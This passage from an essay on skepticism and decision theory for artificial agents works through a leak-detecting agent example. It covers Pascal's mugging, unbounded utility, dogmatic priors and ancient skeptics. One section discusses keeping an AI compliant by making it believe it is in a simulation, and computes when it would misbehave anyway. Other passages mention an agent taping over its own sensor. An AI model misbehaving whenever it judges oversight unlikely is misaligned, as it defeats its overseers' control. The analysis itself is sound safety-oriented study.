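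Many people think the detective should return to 0.5. Schoenfield argues that conditionalization won't bring her credence all the way back. The fingerprints are equally strong evidence against Lucy whether or not the detective is tired. She could therefore reason that Lucy is almost certainly guilty, so this must be one of the nights when her analysis was right. Defenders of the 0.5 answer reply that she must set aside her analysis of the evidence when she judges how reliable it was, which leaves her only her record and her starting credence.

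But if she may set aside one piece of reasoning, it isn't clear where she should stop. Her judgment about her reliability also comes from her reasoning, and so does her judgment about that judgment. Hume thought this regress would destroy all belief, because each new doubt should lower our confidence a little. If each doubt multiplies a credence by 0.99, the credence falls below 0.4 after 100 doubts and below 0.01 after 500.

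But a new doubt needn't lower the credence. Suppose an agent estimates that its calculations are right 99% of the time, and then realizes that the true figure is equally likely to be 98% or 100%. The chance that its next calculation is right is still 99%. An estimate can be too low as well as too high, so the decline in confidence that Hume described isn't inevitable. The agent still has to rely on some of its reasoning to work this out, and it can't check all of its reasoning at once.

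The same method of setting things aside also leads back to radical doubt. If we set aside induction, we can't recover the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow, yet hardly anyone gives it up for that reason. David Christensen and Katia Vavova propose that we should lower our confidence when we have good independent reason to think we made a mistake, but not when we merely lack independent reason to think we were right. The detective's poor record is such a reason, but the skeptic about induction offers none.

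Schoenfield argues that nobody who aims only at accuracy could be guided by this principle. Suppose the detective is deciding whether to return to 0.5. If she still relies on her analysis of the evidence, she will think Lucy is almost certainly guilty, so 0.5 will look much less accurate to her than a high credence. If she has set the analysis aside, 0.5 will look best, whether she had a positive reason to suspect a mistake or only lacked a reason to trust herself. She either relies on the analysis or doesn't, so she has no neutral position from which she could use Christensen and Vavova's distinction to decide.

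This shows that an agent may not be able to tell from its own perspective when to doubt itself, though Schoenfield allows that the distinction might still be a truth about rationality. A designer is better placed to decide when the agent should doubt itself, as in Schoenfield's example of programming a robot to explore Mars. If the designer knows that the robot does no better than chance at some calculation when its battery is low, the robot should discard the result in those conditions and go back to its prior. If the designer is certain that the robot will work properly, it should ignore Martians who tell it that robots like it tend to malfunction. And it should never set aside everything it knows about Earth just because it couldn't recover those beliefs afterwards.

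The robot would doubt itself where its designer expects errors, even if it couldn't justify the pattern of its doubts. The designer can justify this pattern only by induction from past tests of batteries and processors.

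## When radical doubt changes what the agent does, and when it stops it acting

Even after the agent has updated on its evidence, it keeps some credence in hypotheses on which most of its beliefs are false. Whether that stops it from acting depends less on how large the credence is than on what the hypotheses imply about the results of its acts. "Paralysis" also covers four different failures:

- *No verdict.* The agent's principles don't evaluate its acts at all, for example because the expected utilities are undefined.
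- *No act ranked above another.* The principles apply, but they don't favor any act.
- *Inaction ranked first.* The principles recommend doing nothing.
- *Endless deliberation.* The agent always has a reason to investigate or think a little longer before it acts.

These failures require different repairs. An agent that ranks no act above another may only need a way to pick one. But if an agent's principles recommend inaction, it follows them correctly by doing nothing, so it has no reason to think anything is wrong.

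### Doubt that only lowers the stakes

Suppose that after one alarm the leak agent has a credence of 0.9 that there is no building and its readings come from a rig. If so, nothing it does affects anything it cares about, and closing the valve is exactly as good as leaving it open. If there is a building, closing is better by 17.9, as before. The overall advantage of closing is therefore 0.1 × 17.9, or about 1.8:

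| Credence in the rig | Advantage of closing the valve |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 |
| 0.5 | 9.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.999 | 0.018 |

The advantage of closing the valve shrinks but stays positive unless the agent's credence in the rig is exactly 1, which would produce a tie. An expected-utility maximizer needs only a small difference to choose. This case best supports the reply to Corabi, because the agent can concede nearly everything to the skeptic and still close the valve.

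The result requires that the acts make no difference at all if the skeptical hypothesis is true. If closing the valve used electricity that the agent valued at 1 even on a rig, the agent would stop closing the valve once its credence that it was on a rig passed about 0.95.

Some agents don't need even this much. Suppose an agent's only goal is for its drain sensor to report a dry floor. A perfect duplicate of the building returns the same reports for the same acts, so closing the valve is better by 17.9 whatever credence the agent gives the duplicate. But such an agent would be just as satisfied if someone covered the sensor with tape, and it might do this itself.

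Doubt about induction works differently, because the agent's acts still matter if the skeptic is right. If the alarm's two error rates have swapped, an alarm favors leaving the valve open by a margin of 9.9. The alarm is also evidence for the swap, since a swapped alarm rings most of the time. Given both effects, the agent should leave the valve open after one alarm if its prior credence in a swap was above about 0.12. The doubt then changes what the agent does without stopping it from acting. The agent can also address the doubt by testing the alarm again.

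### When to stop investigating

An agent that can always test again might never act. A theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967 seems at first to make this problem worse. Under the theorem, an agent should never expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before it chooses, and should expect to do better if the evidence might change its choice. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an unpublished note by Ramsey and a 1931 article by Hosiasson.

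Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, gives a short proof that waiting for a test result can't have a lower expected utility than choosing now. An agent that chooses now picks one act for all possible results. If it waits, it can still pick that act whatever the result, but it can also pick a different one when the result makes that act better.

Suppose the leak agent has heard one alarm and can take a free reading from the second sensor:

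| | Second alarm rings | Second alarm is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.301 | 0.699 |
| Credence in a leak afterwards | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Best act | Close | Leave open |
| Expected utility | −10 | −2 |

Waiting has an expected utility of 0.301 × (−10) + 0.699 × (−2), or about −4.4. Closing the valve now has an expected utility of −10, so the reading is worth about 5.6.

The theorem doesn't imply that the agent should wait forever, because evidence is rarely free. If a leak would do 25 worth of damage while the agent waited, waiting would reduce expected utility by 0.279 × 25, or about 7, and the agent should close the valve at once. The possible gain from more readings is also limited. If the agent could find out for certain whether there was a leak, its expected utility would be about −2.8, so all the readings after the second can't add more than about 1.6 in total. If each reading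 reduces utility by a fixed amount, the total loss will eventually exceed that.

Skyrms notes that the gain is zero when every possible result leads to the same act. No reading can change the odds between the building and the perfect duplicate, so investigating which one the agent is in isn't worth even the slightest effort or delay. Even a conclusive test for whether it was on a rig wouldn't benefit the agent. It would close the valve if it learned it was in the building, and closing the valve would be as good as any other act if it learned it was on a rig, so it may as well close the valve without testing.

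The theorem has limits. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the unqualified conclusion clearly false. Skyrms lists some of the assumptions:

- The test must not affect what the agent is trying to find out. He recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry, and lights it to make sure.
- The agent must be certain that it will conditionalize on the result and then choose the best act.
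- The agent must not follow evidential decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent would decline a free look into the opaque box. It knows that it would take both boxes after looking, which is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

*Can free evidence be bad?* argues that Good's theorem also fails for imprecise credences under the plausible decision rules. But these exceptions to the theorem mostly give an agent reasons to avoid evidence, and none makes it investigate a duplicate forever.

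Skyrms also extends the theorem to an agent that thinks for longer, provided it trusts how thinking will change its beliefs. But thinking takes time too, and working out how long to think takes more thinking. A designer can end that regress with a fixed time limit.

### Small probabilities and large penalties

So far, none of the skeptical hypotheses has counted against closing the valve. Suppose instead that the agent gives a credence of one in a million to a hypothesis on which someone runs the rig and will impose a penalty if the agent closes the valve. A penalty of 1 million lowers the expected utility of closing by 1, which isn't enough to change the decision. Once the penalty passes about 18 million, the agent should leave the valve open, even though the alarm is still ringing and the agent is still almost certain that there is no such person.

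Anyone who can talk to the agent can exploit this. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) describes *Pascal's mugging*, which it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom. In its example, someone who claims to control the universe threatens an AI whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips. They say they will eradicate paperclips everywhere unless the AI hands over a few resources. A credence of 10^(−12) in the threat may be enough to make the AI comply. The leak agent would obey someone who threatened a billion floods, each with a utility of −100, if its credence in the threat were above about 1.8 × 10^(−10).

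A prior based on description length doesn't reduce the agent's credence in bigger threats nearly fast enough to stop the mugger from gaining by exaggerating. Changing "10^9 floods" to "10^1000 floods" adds three characters. At 8 bits each, that divides the prior by about 17 million, while it multiplies the threat by 10^991.

The 2020 paper suggests that the AI might change its own utility function so that giving in would no longer maximize utility. But the AI would judge this change by its present utility function, which counts the threatened loss in full. It would favor the change only if immunity made threats rarer, which is plausible when the threats come from human muggers but not when they come from someone who has already set up the rig.

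### Utilities without a limit

If there is no limit to how good or bad an outcome can be, the agent may not be able to compare its acts. The simplest example is the St. Petersburg game, which Casper discusses. The prize starts at 2 dollars and doubles each time a fair coin lands heads, and the game ends at the first tails. The player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 dollars, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 dollar to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite, and an agent that valued money linearly would pay any price to play.

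Nobody needs to offer the agent this game for the problem to arise. de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, shows that a prior over all computable environments already contains something like it. His agent's utility depends on what it observes and has no upper limit, and a program can find observations worth more than any given number. The argument then goes as follows:

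1. List all computer programs, and let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first *n* programs outputs. For any function that a computer can calculate, B(n) is larger for infinitely many values of *n*.
2. For each *n*, there is an environment that fits everything the agent has observed and will then produce observations worth at least B(n).
3. The prior probability of these environments can't shrink faster than some computable rate, because the prior gives each computable environment at least a certain computable weight.
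4. So for infinitely many of them, the utility multiplied by the probability is at least 1.
5. A sum with infinitely many such terms has no finite value. It is either infinite or, if there are also large negative terms, possibly undefined.

The same holds in reverse if losses have no limit. If neither gains nor losses have a limit, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, and the agent is paralysed because it can't rank them. More evidence doesn't help, because infinitely many such environments fit any number of readings. The leak agent got definite values of −10 and −27.9 only because its designer gave it a short list of outcomes.

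De Blanc says his most questionable assumption may be that utility depends only on observations. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that cares about actual buildings, though he thinks the argument might extend to some such agents. The theorem is a problem for a designer who wanted to avoid the problem of the perfect duplicate by giving the agent a goal about its own readings, because it covers goals of that kind.

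Unlimited utilities can also produce endless deliberation. In one of Casper's *procrastination paradoxes*, an agent holds $2 and may quit or flip a coin. Heads triples its money, while tails on the *k*th flip wipes it out and costs the agent another *k* dollars. Flipping once and then quitting has an expected value of 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 1 = $2.50, which is more than the $2 from quitting now. If the agent wins, it holds $6, and one more flip has an expected value of $8. Another flip always looks better than quitting, so the agent keeps flipping until it loses everything. Planning ahead doesn't fully solve this, because for any plan to quit after some number of flips, quitting one flip later is better.

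### Bounding utility or ignoring small probabilities

De Blanc considers several ways to avoid this problem. The agent could have a goal that doesn't depend only on its observations, a utility function that no computer can calculate, or a prior that leaves out some computable environments. He thinks the simplest may be a bounded utility function. *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) shows that the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded.

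*Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* attributes an independent argument for bounding utility to Robert Aumann. If utility had no upper limit, then for any chance of survival, however small, there would be a prize good enough that a person should risk a long and happy life for it. Few people would accept such a gamble.

Suppose the designer sets −1,000 as the lowest utility any outcome can have for the leak agent. A penalty for closing the valve can then change the agent's choice only if its credence in the penalty is above about 0.018. This protects the agent from the mugger, but it also makes ten floods and ten million floods equally bad, with a utility of −1,000 each. The agent would therefore prefer a coin toss between no floods and ten million floods to ten floods for certain, because the coin toss has an expected utility of −500. A utility function that leveled off gradually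 would behave better for small numbers of floods but would have the same problem near the limit. The designer can't avoid this just by setting a much larger limit either. With a limit of −100 million, the hypothesis with a credence of one in a million can still reverse the choice about the valve.

The other common remedy is to ignore any possibility whose probability is below some cutoff, such as one in 100,000. This also stops the mugger and is closer to how people usually behave, but it makes the agent's choices depend on how it divides up the possibilities. Suppose a pipe has a one-in-a-million chance of bursting in any given hour. An agent that considers each hour separately will ignore the risk every time, although the chance of a burst within ten years is about 8%. If it considers the ten years together instead, it could also group all the hypotheses on which closing the valve brings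 an enormous penalty, and their total probability might be above the cutoff.

An agent that ignores small probabilities also violates the independence axiom, since it prefers no flood to a flood but is indifferent between a tiny chance of no flood and the same tiny chance of a flood. Bounded utility is compatible with all of the standard axioms, so it seems the better remedy for an artificial agent if the designer can accept the agent's indifference near the limit.

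### Mirror hypotheses

A natural response to the penalty for closing the valve is that there could equally be a penalty for leaving it open. If each hypothesis has a credence of one in a million and each penalty is 100 million, both acts lose 100 in expected utility, and closing is still better by 17.9.

However, the cancellation has to be quite precise. With these penalties, the two credences must be within about 18% of each other, or the more likely penalty will determine what the agent does. If the penalties were 10^12, the credences would have to agree to within about 0.002%. A prior based on program length is unlikely to give credences this close, because a one-bit difference in length makes one hypothesis twice as probable as the other.

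Suppose instead that the agent has imprecise credences, and that its credence in each hypothesis can be anything from 0 to one in a million, independently of the other. The advantage of closing the valve then ranges from about −82 (17.9 − 100) to about +118 (17.9 + 100). Under maximality, the agent prefers one act to another only if every probability function in its set gives that act the higher expected utility, so it prefers neither act to the other.

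This may not be paralysis. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, explains that on this rule the agent has no preference between the acts but isn't indifferent either. This is a preferential gap like the one between the egg and the album, so a small improvement to one act doesn't make the agent prefer it. Adding 1 to the value of closing, for example, only changes the range to between −81 and +119. Maximality permits both acts, so an agent that picks one at random violates no principle and doesn't get stuck.

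But permission to do either is a poor result for an agent whose job is to respond to leaks. Suppose the alarm rings a thousand times and the agent becomes practically certain that there is a leak. Closing the valve is then better by 90 on the ordinary hypothesis, and the full range runs from −10 to +190. Because that range still includes negative values, maximality permits the agent to leave the valve open, so the agent can act, but its evidence no longer influences what it does.

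The other decision rules do no better overall. The worst-case rule selects closing the valve, because the worst case is about −110 if the agent closes it and −128 if the agent leaves it open. But the rule would select leaving the valve open if the penalty for closing were 20% larger. In *Cluelessness*, Greaves also considers a restrictive rule that permits an act only if no other act is better on any probability function in the set. That rule forbids both closing the valve and leaving it open, so the agent can't do anything without breaking it.

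Permissive rules can also let an agent pass up a certain gain over several choices. In an example of Elga's that Mogensen discusses, the agent is offered two bets in a row. The first pays 15 if some claim is false and loses 10 if it is true. The second pays 15 if the claim is true and loses 10 if it is false. Accepting both guarantees a gain of 5, but if the agent's credences in the claim run from 0.2 to 0.8, maximality permits it to decline each bet.

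### Cluelessness

Greaves and Mogensen write about people rather than machines, and their hypotheses are far less exotic than that of a rig with a vengeful operator. Almost anything we do has large effects that we can't foresee. In Greaves's example, someone stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they later conceive, and so everything those children do. She points out that these effects don't fade with time, and that we can't expect them to actually cancel out. When many independent effects are each equally likely to be good or bad, the typical size of their total grows with the number of effects.

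Greaves argues that our expectations of these effects do cancel. Any story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator has an exact counterpart in which *not* helping her does, and we have no more reason to believe one than the other. Greaves calls this *simple cluelessness* and thinks it is harmless. Her argument relies on a limited principle of indifference. She admits that nobody knows how to state the limits, but thinks this case clearly falls within them.

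This suggests a better way to set up the leak agent, whose trouble came from letting its credences in the two penalty hypotheses vary independently. If the hypotheses are mirror images, every probability function in the agent's set should give both the same credence, even if the functions disagree about what that credence is. The advantage of closing the valve is then 17.9 on every function, and maximality requires the agent to close it.

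Greaves thinks *complex cluelessness* is a real problem. It arises when we have some reasons to expect one act to have better long-run effects, other reasons to expect the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bednets. Saving children's lives affects population size, though studies disagree about how, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so the principle of indifference doesn't apply.

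Mogensen takes this further by comparing the Against Malaria Foundation, which saves a young child's life for about $4,500, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 to grant a sick child's wish. The long-run effects of either donation could be much larger than these benefits, especially if the donation slightly changed the risk of human extinction. Mogensen argues that the evidence is so ambiguous that at least one reasonable probability function favors Make-A-Wish. An impartial donor who follows maximality therefore doesn't have to prefer the Against Malaria Foundation. Mogensen claims only that no rival to maximality is clearly better, not that maximality is correct.

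There are objections from both directions. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, and that cluelessness is a worse problem than Greaves believes. On the other side, *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* points out that no sharp line separates plausible from implausible probability functions, so a verdict of maximality can depend on an arbitrary choice about which extreme functions to include. For the leak agent, lowering the upper limit for the two penalty hypotheses from one in a million to one in six million would make closing the valve better on every function in the set, and a designer could not determine from any evidence which limit is right.

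A mugger's message turns a simple case into a complex one. Before the message arrives, the agent has no more reason to expect a penalty for closing the valve than for leaving it open. Afterwards it has some evidence of a penalty for one of these actions, but the message might also be a test of whether the agent ignores threats.

### Priors on which inaction is best

A prior can satisfy all the usual requirements and still single out doing nothing, which none of the cases so far does. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* for AIXI, an idealized agent that uses a universal prior over computable environments and chooses the acts with the highest expected future reward. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and so does the value of a policy, which is a weighted average of its expected rewards.

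Take any policy that a computer can follow, such as "do nothing". Leike and Hutter construct a *dogmatic prior* that makes AIXI stick to it:

1. Start with any universal prior, and call its mixture of environments the ordinary mixture.
2. Define a new environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent does nothing. The first time the agent does anything else, the reward drops to 0 and stays there forever. They call this outcome hell.
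3. Choose a small number ε, and build a new prior that gives the hell environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2. Every computable environment still has a positive weight, so this is also a universal prior.
4. While the agent does nothing, both parts predict the same observations. The odds between them stay at 1 to ε whatever the agent sees.
5. If the agent continues to do nothing, it expects the same reward under both parts.
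6. If it does anything else, it gets 0 under the hell environment and at most 1 under the ordinary mixture. The expected value is at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.
7. So whenever the agent expects doing nothing to be worth more than ε, doing nothing is the only optimal act.

With ε = 0.05, for example, the agent has a credence of about 0.95 in hell. Suppose that, on the ordinary mixture, closing the valve is worth 0.9 and doing nothing is worth 0.1. The agent then values closing the valve at 0.9 × 0.05/1.05, or about 0.04, so it does nothing.

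The hell environment works like the perfect duplicate, except that the agent's acts matter in it. Because they matter, the choice of machine does more harm here than in prediction. An agent that only predicts will eventually see evidence against a bad hypothesis, but an agent that acts may have to do something to get that evidence, and the dogmatic prior makes every such act look disastrous. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proves a version of the theorem that starts from any Bayesian mixture over this class of environments, so the problem isn't limited to one unusual mixture.

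The theorem doesn't show that a typical prior is dogmatic. Leike and Hutter say we should consider the machine behind a dogmatic prior unnatural, but they report that no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Requiring that the machine can imitate an ordinary one with a short program wouldn't exclude the dogmatic prior's machine, since with ε = 0.01 this takes only 7 extra bits. The agent also abandons its policy once it expects almost no reward from following it. If a flood would reduce all future rewards to nearly 0, even the dogmatic agent would close the valve.

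One remedy, by Tor Lattimore, is to make the agent explore more than its prior recommends. On average, its results then approach the best possible ones, whatever the prior. But this agent must sometimes do things it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous, and some of them will be. A designer who knows that the prior is sensible would do better without the extra exploration.

Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior* for an agent that only cares about a fixed number of steps. Under this prior, every policy is equally good. For every hypothesis on which "close" closes the valve at a given step, another with the same weight swaps the commands' effects at that step. The agent therefore can't learn from its observations what its next command will do, much as Carnap's agent with an infinite λ learns nothing from past alarms. All acts tie, so the agent's choice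 depends entirely on its tie-breaking rule.

A moral rule can also make an agent prefer inaction, without any unusual prior. *The Paralysis Argument* claims that ordinary constraints against doing harm, combined with the unforeseeable effects of everyday actions, imply that we should try to do as little as possible. Suppose a designer makes the leak agent count harm that it causes twice as heavily as harm that it merely allows. Suppose also that the unforeseeable effects of closing the valve have expected harms and expected benefits of 1,000 each. These would cancel without the rule, but with it they come to −1,000, a loss far larger than the 17.9 that the agent gains by closing the valve. If leaving the valve open counts as merely allowing whatever follows, the agent will never close it. A rule that sounds like a sensible safety measure can therefore stop the agent acting, which the skeptic's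 arguments usually can't do.

### Agents that believe they are simulated

Casper describes how a skeptical hypothesis could change an agent's behavior in a way its designers might welcome. Suppose an AI believes it is probably in a simulation, and that the people running the simulation will switch it off if they disapprove of what it does. It then has a reason to behave as they would want, whatever its own goals are. Casper suggests that designers could encourage this belief, for instance by telling a system that they had simulated its predecessors before building them.

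He notes that this works better if there is a limit to how much utility the agent can gain. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.6 that it is in a simulation, where it would lose 100 units of utility by misbehaving. If it could gain at most 100 by misbehaving in the real world, the expected value of misbehaving is 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20, so it cooperates. If it could gain 1,000, the expected value is +340, so it misbehaves even though it thinks it is probably in a simulation. Bounded utility therefore makes the agent give more weight to a simulation it considers likely, just as it protects the agent from a mugger's improbable claims about huge stakes.

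Casper also warns that the belief may fade if nobody ever intervenes. If the agent expected the simulators to intervene with a probability of 0.1 each day, its credence of 0.6 would fall to about 0.15 after 20 days without an intervention. But if it thought they would intervene only when it misbehaved, the absence of intervention on days when it behaved well would be no evidence either way. Its belief would then last for the same reason the dogmatic prior does.

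Such an agent would stop acting only if it thought the simulators wanted it to do nothing. If it couldn't tell what they wanted, it would have to consider that they might punish it either for closing the valve or for leaving it open. Its credence in these simulators, unlike its credence in the operator of an imaginary rig, would be well above one in a million, so it couldn't dismiss them by ignoring small probabilities.

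## What designers can add to the principles

Many of these failures come from what an agent starts with, such as a dogmatic prior or an unbounded utility function, and better calculation won't fix them. People also start with commitments they can't defend against a skeptic, and they act anyway. Since ancient Greece, philosophers have asked how people do this, and a designer could turn most of the philosophers' answers into rules for a machine.

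### Acting without belief

The Greek skeptics of the third century BCE suspended judgment about nearly everything. Their opponents objected that nobody who did this could act, which is known as the *apraxia* charge, from the Greek for inaction. Corabi makes the same argument about machines. The Stoics pressed the objection hardest, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* (2010) explains the theory of action behind it. On this theory, an action is caused by a person's assent to the impression that something is to be done, so someone who never assents never acts.

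Arcesilaus, who led Plato's Academy at the time, denied that action needs assent. Someone leaving a room perceives the door, which is enough to keep them from walking into the wall. But impressions often conflict, and a person who responded to all of them at once would be unable to act. So Arcesilaus added that the skeptic goes with whatever seems more reasonable.

Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, gives a fuller rule. He grants that honey appears sweet and doubts only whether it is sweet in its own nature. He says appearances are enough to live by and names four guides: our natural capacity for sensation and thought, needs such as hunger, laws and customs, and the skills of a trade. A machine's counterparts could be its sensors and software, its built-in goals, the building regulations and a maintenance manual. The leak agent would close the valve when the alarm rings because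 the manual requires it, without having an opinion about whether any pipe exists.

An agent can act on this rule without claiming to justify any belief. But the manual still needs a source, because the connection between ringing and leaks, unlike the ringing itself, is not an appearance. Sextus allows elsewhere that smoke can bring fire to mind because people have observed the two together, but he doesn't try to defend this inductive habit. An agent that follows customs and manuals also repeats their mistakes.

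Aristotle had already argued that a person's pursuing some things and avoiding others shows that they have beliefs. If so, an agent that closes the valve whenever the alarm rings believes there is a leak when it does so, whatever its designer calls this state. The dispute matters less for an expected-utility maximizer, which closes the valve with a credence of 0.279 in a leak. That credence is hardly assent, so the Stoic premise that action requires assent is false of this agent. But the agent still needs the credence, and Sextus offers no way to get one.

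### Following the persuasive

Carneades, who led the Academy in the second century BCE, came closer to a rule engineers could use. In everyday matters, the skeptic follows a persuasive impression. In more important matters, the impression must also fit with the impressions around it, and in matters that affect happiness, the skeptic must examine all of these impressions closely. In his example, a coiled object in a dark room looks like a rope but could be a snake, so the skeptic pokes it with a stick before picking it up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carneades* (2004), the number of checks depends on the time available and the stakes, and no number of checks rules out error.

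This resembles the earlier advice on when the leak agent should consult its second sensor. The two differ when there is no time to check. After one alarm, "no leak" is still more probable, at 0.721. An agent that acted on whichever hypothesis it found more persuasive would leave the valve open, which is worse than closing it by 17.9. Carneades can reply that high stakes call for more checks, but that doesn't settle what the agent should do when it can't check any further.

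The rule also needs a starting point. *Pithana and probabilia* (2018) proposes that, for Carneades, an impression is initially persuasive because it fits what the person already thinks. An agent with no earlier views would then find nothing persuasive, so the designer has to supply some, much as with a prior. All the checks compare impressions with other impressions, so they can't detect a perfect duplicate.

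Scholars disagree about how seriously Carneades meant this theory. Obdrzalek (2006), in *Living in Doubt*, calls its status unclear because he may have offered it only to answer the apraxia charge, the objection that a sceptic who withholds assent cannot act. Carneades defended two versions. In one, the wise person follows persuasive impressions without ever assenting to them, so the rule only produces action. In the other, the wise person assents while accepting that they may be wrong, so the rule also gives beliefs some support. An agent that reports a credence of 0.88 is closer to the second version.

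Carneades also observed that people in a state of madness act on their impressions as readily as anyone else. A thermostat with a broken sensor likewise keeps switching the heating on. It is easy to build something that acts, but we want an agent that acts on the right impressions.

### Hume on natural belief

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), Hume doubted that anyone could live as the ancient skeptics recommended, because "nature is always too strong for principle". He predicted that if everyone did follow the skeptics' principles, people would sink into lethargy and die of their unmet needs. People avoid this because they form beliefs without needing arguments. Someone who has often felt heat near a flame can't help expecting heat from the next one. Hume thought nature was wise to leave such necessary beliefs to instinct, since reasoning is slow and often goes wrong.

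In a machine, this would be an update routine that runs on every reading, whatever the agent concludes about skepticism. Unlike Sextus's rule, it gives the agent beliefs as well as actions. But it doesn't justify those beliefs, just as Hume's explanation of why we expect the next flame to be hot doesn't show that we are right to expect it.

If no argument can interrupt an agent's routine, the agent will ignore good arguments too. Suppose the alarm has rung in all 1,000 leak tests, and then a technician cuts its wire and explains what she has done. After five silent tests in a row, an agent that learned only by Carnap's rule, with λ = 2, would still have a credence of 0.994 that the alarm will ring in the next test. So the designer should protect the routine from arguments about induction in general but not from reports like the technician's, and needs some way to tell them apart.

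### Hinges and entitlements

In notes published as *On Certainty* in 1969, Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that doubting one thing requires not doubting others. An engineer who tests an alarm takes for granted that her test equipment exists and that her notes don't change on their own overnight. Wittgenstein compared such commitments to the hinges on which a door turns. On many readings, he thought they were neither justified nor unjustified, because anything we offered in their support would already rely on them.

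The simplest way to build in a hinge is to give "there is a building" a credence of 1, but then no evidence could lower it. Wittgenstein also compared hinges to a riverbed, which shifts, but more slowly than the water. A rule closer to his view would have the agent spend no effort investigating its hinges but let its designer change them at the next service. Either rule lets the agent investigate, and so act, without justifying the hinge.

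One of Sextus's five standard arguments, the mode of hypothesis, says that if someone who stops a regress by assuming something deserves belief, so does someone who assumes the opposite. This objection seems right about the justification of hinges. A program that fixed the probability of "there is only a test rig" at 1 would run just as smoothly as one that assumed the opposite.

In 2004 the philosopher Crispin Wright tried to say which assumptions we may make without evidence. Roughly, someone is *entitled* to trust a presupposition of their inquiry if they have no sufficient reason to think it false, and if any attempt to justify it would rest on further presuppositions that are no more secure. Wright goes further than Hume by claiming that this trust is rational even though nobody has justified the presupposition. An agent that followed this rule would give such presuppositions a high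 starting credence, which evidence could still lower. This would supply the confidence that White's argument required.

Wright's conditions may show only that we must trust something if we want to inquire at all. That looks like a practical reason to trust a presupposition, not a reason to think it is true. On a perfect duplicate, the agent will never have a reason to think its presupposition false, so it will remain entitled to trust a false presupposition. Wright can accept this, because he never meant entitlement to guarantee truth. A more practical problem for a designer is that entitlement doesn't specify a starting credence. Credences of 0.999 and 0.999999 both count as trust, but they can lead to different acts when a skeptical hypothesis involves a large penalty.

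### Worley's argument

So far the agent has needed the assumptions. Worley (2018), in *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, argues that the people designing it need them as well. His subject is alignment, the problem of making an artificial general intelligence act in line with human interests. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. We can't know anything reliably unless we already know something reliably. This is *epistemic circularity*, and it probably has no complete solution.
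2. The least bad response is to pick a few assumptions and reason as if we knew them.
3. We can't adequately assess how likely these assumptions are to be true, so we must choose them on some other basis.
4. Mistakes about alignment differ greatly in cost. If researchers reject a method that would have worked, they lose comparatively little. If they trust a method that fails, the result could be an existential catastrophe.
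5. So researchers should choose the assumptions that make it least likely that they will trust a method that fails.

Worley applies this rule to two questions: whether there are moral facts and whether advanced AI will have a mind. An AI built on the assumption that there are moral facts to discover may settle on arbitrary principles if there are none, so he recommends leaving the first question open. On the second, a method that works only on the system's algorithms and behavior should still work if the system turns out to have a mind, while a method that works by engaging with its mind will fail if it has none. Worley still recommends assuming that there is a mind, even though the rule seems to favor the opposite, because he thinks methods that ignore the mind will probably fail anyway.

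That last step is a problem for the argument. Worley overrides his rule with an estimate of which methods are likely to succeed, although he introduced the rule because some assumptions are too uncertain for such estimates. The rule also requires comparing how likely different mistakes are, so it can't replace credences. It works better as advice to consider what happens if an assumption is wrong.

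The advice is sensible for the leak agent. If the designer wrongly assumes that there is a building, nothing is lost, but if the designer wrongly assumes that there is only a rig, the building may flood. This is a reason to act as though the building exists, but it is not evidence that it does. The argument fails if someone might run the rig and punish the agent for closing the valve, because wrongly assuming that there is a building could then do harm too.

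### A prior without simulations

A designer could try to remove such a hypothesis altogether. *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* describes a hypothetical field called *metacosmology*, which would study which simple laws of nature produce universes with intelligent life, what the inhabitants would want, and what resources they would have. Kosoy suggests that researchers could use this to work out how probable different simulation hypotheses are, and might then be able to engineer an "atheist prior" that excludes them. She adds that this might be very difficult in practice, and that the knowledge could be dangerous, since we would need to commit in advance to refusing blackmail from potential simulators.

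An atheist prior would protect an agent from the simulators in Christiano's argument about the universal prior, and from the rig operator who punishes it for closing the valve. But the designer has to recognize which hypotheses to exclude. The same program can describe a pipe or a rig, so the designer can't identify simulations just by searching a list of programs. And some simulation hypotheses are ordinary, because engineers test agents on simulators before installing them.

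Suppose an agent with an atheist prior is on such a rig, which repeatedly plays one day of recorded data. On Tuesday the flow meter's readings match Monday's to the last digit. Say that a working meter in a real building would do this by chance once in a billion times, and that the agent began with a credence of 0.001 that the meter would get stuck in a loop. Since the agent can't consider that it might be on a rig, it concludes that the meter is stuck, at odds of about a million to one. When the pressure gauge and the thermometer also repeat their readings, it concludes that three devices have failed at once. If the engineers then install it in a real building with its memory intact, it will start out distrusting three working instruments.

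Giving the rig a credence of one in a million would have been enough to prevent this. Three independent faults have a prior probability of one in a billion, so after the repeated readings the rig would be 1,000 times as probable as the faults. A very low prior is therefore better than excluding a hypothesis, but it lets the threatening hypotheses back in, so the designer would need something like bounded utility to deal with them.

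### A fixed default action

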